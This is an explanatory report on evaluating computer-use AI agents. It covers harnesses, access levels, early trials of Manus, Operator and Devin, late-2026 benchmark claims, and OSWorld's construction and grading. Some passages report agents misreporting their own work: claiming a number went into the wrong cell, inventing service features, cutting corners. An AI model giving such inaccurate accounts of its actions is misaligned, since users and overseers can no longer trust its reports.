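# Evaluating general-purpose computer-use agents under limited access

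## What is a computer-use agent, and what can an outsider see of it?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a plain-language instruction by operating software step by step. It uses the same programs that people do. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse clicks, keystrokes and scrolling, or it works through a browser or a command line. Typical tasks are filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. Most well-known agents are commercial products, and the companies that sell them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, decide who may test them, through which interface and on what terms. An outsider's evaluation therefore depends on what the tester had access to and how much of the agent's working they could see.

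### The action loop

Suppose a user has an email program and a budget spreadsheet open in separate windows and tells a computer-use agent, "Put the total from the printer's invoice into cell C7 of the budget." The agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot move a mouse, so a second piece of software, the harness, shows it the screen, gives it a list of possible actions and carries out the ones it selects. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

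The harness first sends the model the instruction and the list of available actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions for Claude models, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on a region, several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations and waiting. The model's first reply is often a request for a screenshot, so the harness captures the screen and returns the image. The next reply specifies a left click at a pixel position in that image, and the harness performs it, clicking on the invoice email. A new screenshot shows the email open. The total is in small type, so the model requests a zoom, and the harness returns an enlarged image that shows the total as 1,284.50.

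The model can now return several actions in one reply, such as clicking on cell C7, typing the number, pressing Return and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in that order. Anthropic tells developers to skip the remaining actions if the click fails and report the skipped actions to the model, because the number would otherwise be typed wherever the cursor was. After the last screenshot, the model either requests more actions or replies in text that the job is done, which ends the loop. OpenAI described the same cycle for an earlier model, its Computer-Using Agent, as perception, reasoning and action.

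The harness can also end the loop early. Anthropic's sample program stops after 10 rounds unless the developer changes the number, and one of OpenAI's stops after 20. A step budget is a similar limit on the number of actions.

Agents now have other ways to do this besides screenshots and clicks. OpenAI recommends that developers let GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, write short scripts that operate the interface. The harness runs each script and returns the output, including screenshots. One script can include many clicks, with loops and conditions, so the spreadsheet errand might take two or three rounds. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* describes a browser tool Anthropic has added, which also gives the model the structure of a web page. Two agents can therefore finish the same errand differently, one by looking at the screen and the other largely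 by running code.

Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. In the errand, the agent might report that it entered the number in cell C7 when it had actually entered it in C8.

### Task, run, grader and success rate

The errand becomes a test once someone fixes the starting state (this email, this spreadsheet, C7 empty) and defines success. The instruction, starting state and success condition together make a task. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state to the end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, calls this a "trial", but "trial" can also mean a looser, hands-on test of a product by an outside user, with a few tasks and no automatic grading.

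A grader is whatever decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the computer afterwards. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For the spreadsheet task, a short script could open the saved file and check whether C7 contains 1,284.50. OpenAI's developer guide gives a similar small example, in which the model must make a visitor badge for Mira. The sample program reads the page and reports an error if the words "Badge ready: Mira" are missing, whatever the model answered. If a script can't judge success, for example whether an email suits its context, a person or a second language model may grade the run. A language model used this way is called a model judge.

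The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, so seven successful runs out of ten is 70%. A single run is weak evidence because a model's output varies between attempts, even when nothing else has changed.

An agent's performance on long tasks can be scored in more than one way. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark (a published set of test tasks) of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each has 27 checkpoints on average. Binary completion is the share of runs that met every requirement, while a partial score also gives credit for checkpoints reached in unfinished work. On the same runs, the best configuration in the paper, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary completion of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI has since reported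 72.6% on this benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, and a reader needs to know which scoring method produced that figure before comparing it with either of the other two.

### Model, harness and product

People use the word "agent" for three different things that can be tested. The model is the trained program that turns screenshots into proposed actions. The harness is the software around the model. The product is what a customer buys, which combines a model and a harness with an account, a user interface, permissions, safeguards and usage limits. The three are easy to confuse because companies tend to announce them together under similar names. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is a model. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers it in ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, in Codex, a product for software development, and through an API (application programming interface), which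 lets a customer's own program send requests to the model.

Anthropic's guide says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A model's ability to use a computer cannot be measured without a harness, because the harness gives the model access to a screen. A leaderboard score listed under a model's name is therefore the score of that model in one particular harness.

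A reported speed gain can reflect changes to both the model and the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 1.9-fold gain in the speed of completing tasks on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web errands. The figure compares the new model in the Codex harness, which OpenAI updated at the same time, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as customers then had it. Customers can use the figure to judge what to expect from the upgrade, but researchers can't use it to determine how much of the gain comes from the model.

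The product can also limit what the agent does. According to OpenAI, companies that use GPT-6 Astra can restrict it to approved websites and desktop programs and control uploads and downloads. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Work and Codex have confirmation policies, under which the agent pauses for the user's consent before certain actions. A test with nobody there to answer may well count such a pause as a failure, though the agent has not necessarily failed.

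Even through the API, an outsider can reach the model only with the provider's additions. When a developer switches on Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic's service adds instructions before the developer's. It also runs classifiers on the returned screenshots to flag on-screen text that may be giving the model orders. When the classifiers flag something, they steer the model to check where the order came from. To turn the classifiers off, a developer has to contact Anthropic support.

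### General-purpose agents, 2024 to 2026

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), a survey of 67 systems available at the end of 2024, uses four properties that a system may have to varying degrees: it can reach a goal without being told precisely how, it affects the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it plans over many steps. The index excludes systems that could not take on a diverse range of tasks in an open-ended way, such as tools that only propose fixes for reported software bugs.

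"General-purpose" here means roughly that nobody has fixed the programs or tasks in advance. An agent that works through the screen can in principle use any application with a graphical interface, including old company software that has no other interface, without a purpose-built connection to each one. This generality depends on the whole system, though, and a harness can remove it. In another of OpenAI's sample programs, the model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is allowed only to take screenshots and left-click one control on a made-up parcel page. The model is no less versatile, but the resulting agent can only open one set of pickup details.

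Anthropic released computer use for Claude in 2024. Three more agents followed in 2025: OpenAI's Operator, then Manus, which was invitation-only at first, and then ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with OpenAI's research tool. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, and Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) named Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork as rivals. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила новый режим ChatGPT Work для автоматизации рабочих задач* (2026) reported that the ChatGPT desktop program gained a built-in browser at the same time, as well as the ability to operate programs and files on the user's own machine. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, are open source.

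The models inside these products change faster than the products do. ChatGPT Work started on GPT-5.6. By 17 November 2026 it had GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 points on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. That index covers much more than computer use, so it shows which models lead overall but not which one handles a spreadsheet best.

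### Levels of access

How much an outsider can find out depends first on who chooses the task and who controls the harness.

| Access | Who chooses the task | Who controls the harness | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a demonstration | The developer | The developer | Results that the developer selected |
| Using the product | The outsider | The developer | The result, and such steps as the product displays |
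| Calling the model through an API | The outsider | The outsider | Every screenshot sent and every action returned |
| Reading full logs and settings | Whoever made the runs | Whoever made the runs | The record of each run and the configuration behind it |
| Working inside the developer | Outsider and developer, by agreement | Either | Internal systems, documents and staff as well |

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI emphasised the model's ability to use a computer. The company's announcement included demonstrations of the model filling in an American tax form, hunting for an apartment and getting an appointment at a motor-vehicle office. On that day only a limited set of organisations could use the model, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get access over the following days. During the first stage of this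 staged release, most people can judge the agent only by what OpenAI shows them. A demonstration shows that the agent produced the result at least once, but not how often it succeeds.

A ChatGPT subscriber who opens ChatGPT Work and types in the invoice errand is using the product. The outsider now chooses the task and its awkward details, such as an email with two totals. But the developer can change the model or the harness from one day to the next, so a subscriber who gets a different result on Friday may be unable to tell whether the product changed or the same product gave a different result on another run.

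A tester with API access and their own harness can remove much of that uncertainty. The parcel-page program, for example, uses a fixed page, blocks all other network traffic, limits the model to six steps and checks the page at the end. It can also run a hundred times on a named model. However, the tester is no longer examining the product that customers use, and has to pay for each request. Researchers call this black-box access, which means that the tester can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. The term also applies to an ordinary subscriber's access.

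Full logs let people examine runs they did not conduct. XLANG Lab and its collaborators released the logs of their agents' runs along with the tasks, the test environment and the imitation websites, so a reader who doubts a score can follow a failed expense claim click by click. Such logs can hold only what the API returned to the testers, which excludes the developer's internal records and the settings of its commercial harness. Companies also share less of their software than universities do. In the index by Casper and colleagues, 16 of the 18 academic systems had published code, compared with 17 of the 49 from companies.

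Embedded evaluation gives outside researchers the most access. They work within the developer and can use its internal systems and documents and talk to its staff. Such a researcher could take a task that went wrong in the product, look up which version of the model and harness was running, repeat the task with one safeguard switched off, and ask the engineer who built the safeguard whether the result makes sense. Casper and colleagues found public information on an external safety evaluation, embedded or otherwise, for only six of the 67 systems they surveyed.

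## What did developers claim, and what did the first outside users find?

The first outsiders to test computer-use agents were mostly journalists, bloggers and paying customers, who tried the products on their own tasks. The agents often did worse than the launch announcements had led people to expect. Part of the gap came from the agents' shortcomings and part from differences in testing, since developers and users rarely tried the same tasks under the same conditions. Judging a claim requires knowing who ran the test, which tasks and settings they used, and whether anyone else could repeat it.

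### Manus

Butterfly Effect, a startup based in Wuhan, launched Manus in early March 2025. Manus works on a remote computer, and users can watch it work through a window in the product. In the launch video, Yichao Ji, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, had the agent sort job applications, look for a home in New York and analyse share prices. Ji called the product "truly autonomous", according to Fortune (2025), and the video quickly went viral.

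BGR reported that the company also claimed a lead on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning about what it finds. The company compared Manus with OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, at GAIA's three levels of difficulty.

| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI's Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% |
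| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% |

The lead was about 12 points on the easiest questions and 10 on the hardest, but only one point on those in between. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, which a script can check. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent finds answers, but not whether it can order a meal or book a table, two tasks that journalists soon tried.

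Butterfly Effect produced the Manus scores itself. Fortune noted that the company published no detailed papers with the release, and that Ji said Manus used Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Other researchers could get GAIA's questions, but to test Manus on them they would have needed an invitation code and enough access to the product to run a few hundred questions.

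MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus*, published on 11 March, reported that less than 1% of the people on the waiting list had received an invitation code. TechFinitive's *Manus proves Chinese can hype AI just as much as the US* reported that people resold invitations for thousands of dollars. Critics accused the company of using scarcity to attract attention, and it replied that it did not have enough server capacity.

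Scarcity also affected who could report on the agent. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* that the company seemed to favour high-profile influencers. Ball was not offered a code but managed to try a couple of prompts. Randy (2025), who wrote *I Had Early Access to Manus. Here's My Honest Six-Category Test*, had talked with the product team before the public launch and got access during the internal beta. A company that hands out the codes can influence which opinions appear first, and readers could not tell what a typical user would have experienced. This is no reason to doubt Randy's honesty, and the post includes things the team should fix.

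MIT Technology Review gave Manus three tasks. The first was to list notable journalists who cover technology in China. Manus returned five names, with examples of work for only some of them. When the reporter asked why, Manus gave time constraints as one reason. After the reporter pressed for consistency, Manus produced a list of 30 journalists with their employers and notable stories.

The second task was to find a two-bedroom home in New York for under $900,000. The reporter had asked for some kind of outdoor space, but Manus at first excluded every property without a private terrace or balcony. After the reporter clarified the request, it returned a broader list, sorted into recommendations. The company's own video included a similar task, so this test was the closest of the three to a check of the demonstration.

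In the third and much larger task, the reporter asked Manus for 50 nominees for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35. After about three hours, it had full profiles for only three people. When the reporter pressed further, it supplied 50 names, but some institutions and fields were heavily overrepresented. The reporter gave up when the system warned that its performance might decline if the conversation grew longer.

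The magazine concluded that using Manus was like working with a capable intern who sometimes misunderstands the request or cuts corners but improves with detailed instructions. The reporter also encountered crashes and server overload messages. All three tasks produced something usable after a person had reviewed the first attempt and asked for more, which makes the trial hard to convert into a success rate. For example, a grader would probably have failed the journalist list based on the first answer alone but passed it at the end of the conversation.

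TechCrunch's Kyle Wiggers had less luck asking Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich from a well-rated restaurant that would deliver. The agent crashed after about ten minutes, and on a second attempt it found a suitable sandwich but could not complete the order. It also failed to reserve a table at a restaurant. When asked for a fighting game inspired by the *Naruto* comics, it produced an error after half an hour. BGR's writer could forgive the game's failure, but thought ordering food and booking a table should be very simple for such an agent. Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025) cited Wiggers's results as a reason to doubt the company's claims.

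Butterfly Effect replied that it was a small team and that the main purpose of the closed beta was to "stress-test various parts of the system and identify issues". This is a reasonable defence of the crashes, since an overloaded server can stop a run that the agent would otherwise have finished. An outside user can't tell whether the server or the agent caused a failure. But the company had called the same beta "truly autonomous", and it did not address the restaurant booking in its reply.

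Other testers were kinder, mostly on tasks that ended in a document or a program:

- heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* reported quite remarkable results on a series of tasks. The agent tested its own code and installed the additional software that it needed. It also wrote an acceptable strategy for digital sovereignty, but with an invented reference to Covid that no longer made sense in 2025.
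- UNU, the United Nations University, published a trial with a single request, for a critical analysis of Meta's Llama 4 models. The tester went for coffee and found a detailed report about fifteen minutes later.
- Ball considered Manus the best general-purpose computer-use agent he had tried, though still glitchy and unpredictable.

The trials suggest that Manus was better at research and writing than at transactions on other companies' websites. That would fit a high GAIA score, because GAIA rewards finding information. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the testers used different tasks, most of them made one or two attempts at each, and nobody graded the results by a common standard. Some of the apparent difference may also exist because testers can overlook errors in a detailed report produced in fifteen minutes, but would easily notice that a sandwich they ordered never arrived.

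A more systematic comparison came in October 2025, when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Human graders compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus had the highest score in the original comparison, 2.5%, so even the leading agent failed almost all the projects. ChatGPT agent scored 1.3%. The projects took professionals nearly 29 hours on average, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents handle smaller tasks, such as those involving sandwiches or lists of journalists. Unlike the GAIA figures, these scores came from organisations that did not sell Manus, and graders applied the same standard to every agent.

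### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in the United States. The company reported that the underlying model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. It also reported scores of 58.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager, two benchmarks of web tasks, and noted that most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple.

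OpenAI ran these tests itself, using tasks that other researchers had written and published. This made its claim easier to check than the one for Manus, at least once OpenAI offered the model through its API in March. Until then, outsiders had to use the product. Customers could also expect the model to fail some of their tasks, since it failed more than 60% of the desktop tasks in OpenAI's own test.

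In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Casey Newton describes telling Operator to buy groceries from a local shop in San Francisco. The delivery location was set to Des Moines, and the agent tried to enter the shop's address as the delivery address. After some explanation, it reported that it could not reach the store and asked for suggestions. Newton took over, logged in and selected the shop. Operator could then add items to the basket, but only when Newton asked for them specifically, and the process was painstaking.

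Operator failed this trial under binary completion because it did not complete the errand on its own. A partial score would give it some credit for filling the basket. A customer might also prefer Operator to an agent that sent the bananas to Iowa without asking, because Operator recognised that it was stuck and asked for help. Newton couldn't have learned from OpenAI's launch scores how often a person would need to step in.

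Early access also produced optimistic forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had been given an early look at Operator, expected many people to be using an updated version for ordinary tasks in less than a year, in a comment quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi. The most popular reply on Cowen's own blog disagreed, partly because working through the screen is inherently slow. Neither comment was a test result, and a forecast about a future version is hard to refute by testing the current one.

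In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2025) compared several agents in June and found Operator the best, though he added that this wasn't saying much. In one test, Operator got 13 of the 16 items in a grocery order. Operator had originally run on a version of GPT-4o, but Lee noted that OpenAI had since upgraded it. The January scores therefore did not describe the agent he was using.

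When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July, it published more scores, including 68.9% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, and 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a spreadsheet-editing benchmark on which people scored 71.3%. It also reported that on an internal set of professional tasks, the agent's work matched or beat a person's in about half the cases. Outside researchers could obtain the two benchmarks but not the internal tasks, so they had to trust OpenAI's result on those tasks, which was the most commercially interesting of the three.

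Lee repeated the grocery order a few days after the launch, and ChatGPT agent got 15 of the 16 items. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) called it a big improvement but still not reliable enough for important tasks. The results support both judgments, since the partial score rose from 81% to 94% but neither order was complete, leaving binary completion at zero out of two. A shopper who has to check all 16 items to find the missing one saves less time than the 94% score suggests.

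This pair of trials has an advantage over most others from the period because the same person gave two products from the same developer the same kind of errand a few weeks apart. Lee's expectations and way of writing instructions probably changed little in between. But the shop's website might have changed, and each agent had only one recorded attempt. The difference of two items out of 16 is small, and another run of either product could have narrowed or widened it.

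A study with more users also had mixed results. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) first examined how companies advertise agents and found three kinds of promise: managing a workflow, creating something and supplying insights. The researchers then asked 31 people to try tasks of these kinds with Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but repeatedly had difficulties. Some expected abilities that the agent lacked, and the agents were poor at judging when they needed the user's help. These reactions are better evidence about ordinary users than the first posts about Manus, because the participants did not work for a developer and had not queued for an invitation. However, the study measured usability and is less informative about how often the agents succeed.

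### Devin

Devin is a software development agent from the company Cognition. It works on its own remote computer, with a command line, a code editor and a browser, and users give it instructions in a chat. Cognition announced it in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. One launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in its test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and said this was roughly three times the previous best. At first, only a select group could use it.

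*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes how a team at the research company Answer.AI used Devin for its own work. The first attempts went well. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through the necessary permissions, and copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. It also built a tool for checking claims about past positions of the planets, following instructions sent from a phone.

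The team then tried a wider range of tasks and listed them all. Of the 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The tasks fell into three groups: creating new projects, doing research, and analysing or changing existing code. In one failure, the team asked Devin to deploy several applications together on Railway, a hosting service. Railway did not support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that the service did not have.

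Answer.AI's 15% success rate is close to Cognition's 13.86% only by coincidence. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs a known fault in existing code, and a script runs the project's tests to check the repair. Answer.AI's tasks included new programs and research questions, and the people who wanted the work done also judged the result. If the team had stopped after the spreadsheet and planets tasks, it might have published a favourable review based on two successes in two attempts.

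*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* lists all the tasks in an appendix, so readers can see what the team asked for and disagree with a verdict. They can't repeat the month exactly, because the tasks depended on the team's own projects and Cognition has changed the product since. The list is still stronger evidence than a video of one completed job because it includes the failures, although the people behind each chose their own tasks.

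Practice with Devin also mattered. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), a user at Liquid AI who had at first found Devin disappointing explained why the company kept its subscription. The main lesson was to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work. When a large function was too complicated for Devin to test, for example, the user split it into smaller ones and had Devin test each in turn. The 30–50% is a share of the work rather than a success rate, so it doesn't contradict Answer.AI's three out of 20. An agent that gets halfway may be useful to an engineer who can take over, but Answer.AI would record an unfinished task as a failure.

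Eighteen months after launching Devin, Cognition published a performance review of the agent and said that engineering teams at thousands of companies were using it. Such wide use is evidence of demand and suggests that customers find the product valuable, but it doesn't measure how often the agent finishes a task. Customers may have learned, as the Liquid AI user did, to give it smaller pieces of work. Devin also had time to improve, so neither the 2024 claims nor the early 2025 trial can be assumed to describe the later version.

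### Claims made in late 2026

By September 2026 developers were reporting much higher scores on harder tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra with those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from Sol's 65.7%, and the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to about 40. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

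These figures are more informative than a launch video, and the spread between them is a useful warning to buyers, since the same model scored over 70% on one set of computer tasks and about 40% on another. Researchers can run OSWorld 2.0 through the API, though a different result in their own harness would not by itself show that OpenAI's was wrong. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that some outside evaluators thought inflated scores and opaque testing made it hard to judge how reliable Astra was.

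The demonstrations had also become more ambitious. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* described a launch video in which Astra ordered food while coding a game, two of the tasks Manus had failed when TechCrunch tested it 18 months earlier. Newer agents may succeed where Manus failed, but OpenAI chose what to put in its video, whereas Wiggers chose the TechCrunch tasks without the developer's help. Later that month OpenAI announced another agent, called dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported the company's claim that it could schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems.

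OpenAI addressed errands more directly on 2 November with LifeVal, a benchmark it describes as a measure of how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, "from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork". GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

To choose tasks that people care about, OpenAI started from official surveys of how people spend their time and then asked 3,995 people what they would most like a personal assistant to do. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, based on CNN's reporting, about 100 users then wrote tasks and described the personal context they would give the model. They also wrote the rubrics, which list the criteria for deciding whether an answer is good enough. OpenAI required evidence that these users understood their subject. For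 example, a person who proposed a task on financial planning should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

Tasks in the benchmark may require a model to navigate websites, but they also require it to use details from earlier conversations and reach conclusions that suit the person. In the kindergarten task, for example, the model must consider the family's budget, commute and other needs, not just list nearby kindergartens. The 80% therefore combines several abilities and doesn't separately measure how reliably Astra fills in an online form.

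News reports included scores for individual tasks:

| LifeVal task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding a new home for a family | 100% |
| Organising volunteers before a flood | 98% |
| Arranging to watch a match with a grandmother who lives far away | 96.3% |
| Finding a kindergarten after a move | 93.1% |
| Planning meals for a parent with diabetes | 90.4% |

The first and third of these come from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026). All five are at least ten points above the overall score of 80%, and they average about 95.6%. Other tasks must have pulled the overall score down, so these examples give too favourable an impression. A single pass-or-fail attempt can't score 93.1%, so that figure presumably averages several attempts or includes partial credit for meeting some of the rubric. If it includes partial credit, the overall 80% does not mean that four out of five errands were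 finished.

OpenAI wrote that it had used LifeVal over the past year "to measure and improve" its models. Jenny Yang, a researcher at the company, also said that the test helps OpenAI find where its models are still weak, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı*. This is a sensible use of a test, and some of the rise from 49.3% to 80% may reflect improvement that customers want. But when a developer selects changes by their effect on a set of tasks, the score on those tasks can rise faster than performance on similar ones. An outside group could check this by writing new tasks of the same kind and comparing the two models on them.

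Outsiders can't yet repeat the original test. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* noted that OpenAI had not released the full set of tasks, the grading code, the margins of error or a reproducible leaderboard. Both overall scores are for OpenAI's own models, so a family choosing between ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent can't learn anything about Muse from them.

OpenAI had been more open with *GDPval*, an earlier benchmark of professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI published 220 of them, with the instructions and reference files, and set up a public automated grading service. Everyday errands may be harder to release because they depend on personal context and on live websites that change. OpenAI could still publish invented households and saved copies of the websites. Researchers could then give another company's agent the same kindergarten search and compare the two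 answers.

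## How is a computer-use test built and graded?

Outsiders can't repeat LifeVal, but they can inspect every part of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark on which Operator's model scored 38.1%. OSWorld's builders have published three versions since 2024.

### The original OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks drawn from real uses of computers. Some involve one program, such as an image editor, and others involve several programs or a live website. Each task has its own configuration file, which sets up the computer, and its own grading script.

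The computer is a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. It has its own operating system, files and applications, and a tester can return it to a saved state after every run. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task with the instruction "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located". A run of this task has four stages:

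1. The test software starts the virtual machine and opens a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. It then presses the down-arrow key eight times, which puts the cursor on the ninth line.
2. The harness gives the agent the instruction, and the agent works until it stops or runs out of steps.
3. The test software does any processing the task needs at the end and retrieves the document.
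4. A grading function examines the document and returns a pass or a fail.

The grading function in this example checks whether the picture is on the ninth line. The agent may drag the file into the document, use a menu or run a command, because only the result counts. Xie and colleagues needed 134 grading functions for their tasks, while WebArena uses five for its 812 web tasks. Desktop programs produce results in many more forms, including spreadsheets, photographs and changed system settings.

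People completed 72.36% of the original tasks, and the best agent completed 12.24%. The agents mainly had trouble finding the right place on the screen and knowing how the programs worked.

### The repairs in OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld's builders spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release, but over the next 15 months, users including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people then spent two months fixing the benchmark. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it, published the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

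Some of the problems affected the starting state. In the screenshot task, the eight key presses worked only if Writer had finished loading the document. Otherwise, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place and could fail without making a mistake. The repaired software waits for the document to open before pressing the keys. Other tasks depended on websites that had changed. One required a file that speedtest.net no longer let visitors download, and several shopping sites blocked the agents as robots.

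The team also found that some graders rejected valid solutions. It mostly repaired the graders and left the tasks alone, so new scores would stay roughly comparable with old ones.

Until then, most developers had run OSWorld on their own machines, and some had changed the tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab offered to run the agents itself. A developer who wants a verified score must let the lab publish the agent's harness, but can keep the model private behind an API. Institutions the lab trusts can submit their logs instead.

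When OSWorld-Verified launched, CoAct-1 had the highest score of any agent, 60.76%. In March 2026, Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0%, above the human score of 72.4%. The comparison is loose because the human score comes from the 2024 study, before the repairs, when faulty graders may have failed some people who did the task correctly.

By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* put GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 78.4%. The median OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes, so an employer could learn from these scores that agents handle short desktop chores well, but not whether to trust one with an afternoon's work.

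### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 with 108 new tasks. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them. The annotators learned a field by following tutorials and trying out its software, then drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own work. A second annotator reviewed each draft.

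The team also looked for tasks through interviews with professionals, which produced good ideas but were expensive, and through questionnaires, which produced few usable ones. A language model generated many tasks, but they often had unrealistic documents or combined unrelated steps. The final 108 tasks are plausible examples of computer work but not a random sample. Over 40% belong to research, education and creative production, so a company that mainly processes invoices could see a quite different success rate.

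Two people worked through each task to confirm that it was possible and to estimate how long it would take a skilled user. Each chose a time range, and the team combined the midpoints of the two ranges with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For example, if one person chose one to two hours and the other two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes and the estimate about 137 minutes. The median of 1.6 hours is therefore rough, but it is about 48 times the median for the original OSWorld.

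In the main tests, each model received screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best configuration, so one pass through all 108 tasks cost roughly $7,800. The tasks are public and the model is available through an API, but a journalist or a small research group may not be able to afford even one full pass.

### The reimbursement task

One of the 108 tasks is the expense claim mentioned earlier. The user has attended the AI conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration fee, flights and accommodation paid back. When the run starts, the employer's reimbursement guidelines are open in Writer. Three browser tabs show MailHub (an imitation of Gmail), VaultBank (an imitation online bank) and ExpenseFlow (the system for submitting claims). More documents are on the desktop.

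Much of the information the agent needs is missing from the instruction. The form requires an account code for each kind of expense, and the codes are in the guidelines. It also requires the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear only in a claim the user submitted earlier. The instruction does mention that claim as a source of personal details.

The agent must read the receipts carefully. One lists four nights in Menlo Park at $461.50 a night ($1,846.00), a service fee of $260.61, and taxes of $247.38, for a total of $2,353.99. The agent must enter the total after checking that the same amount left the user's bank account.

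*OSWORLD 2.0* traces one run of this task over 493 steps:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Reached the account codes in the guidelines |
| 10 | Opened the inbox |
| 102 | Opened the Menlo Park receipt |
| 139 | Looked for the user's details in the earlier claim |
| 249 | Filtered the bank records to show travel payments |
| 274 | Ran a script that assembled three documents of evidence |
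| 290 | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | Submitted the claim |

The claim had five expense lines, an approver and three attachments. It also had an error in the location used for the daily allowance, and the attachments were missing a few images. The run scored 0.76 out of 1.

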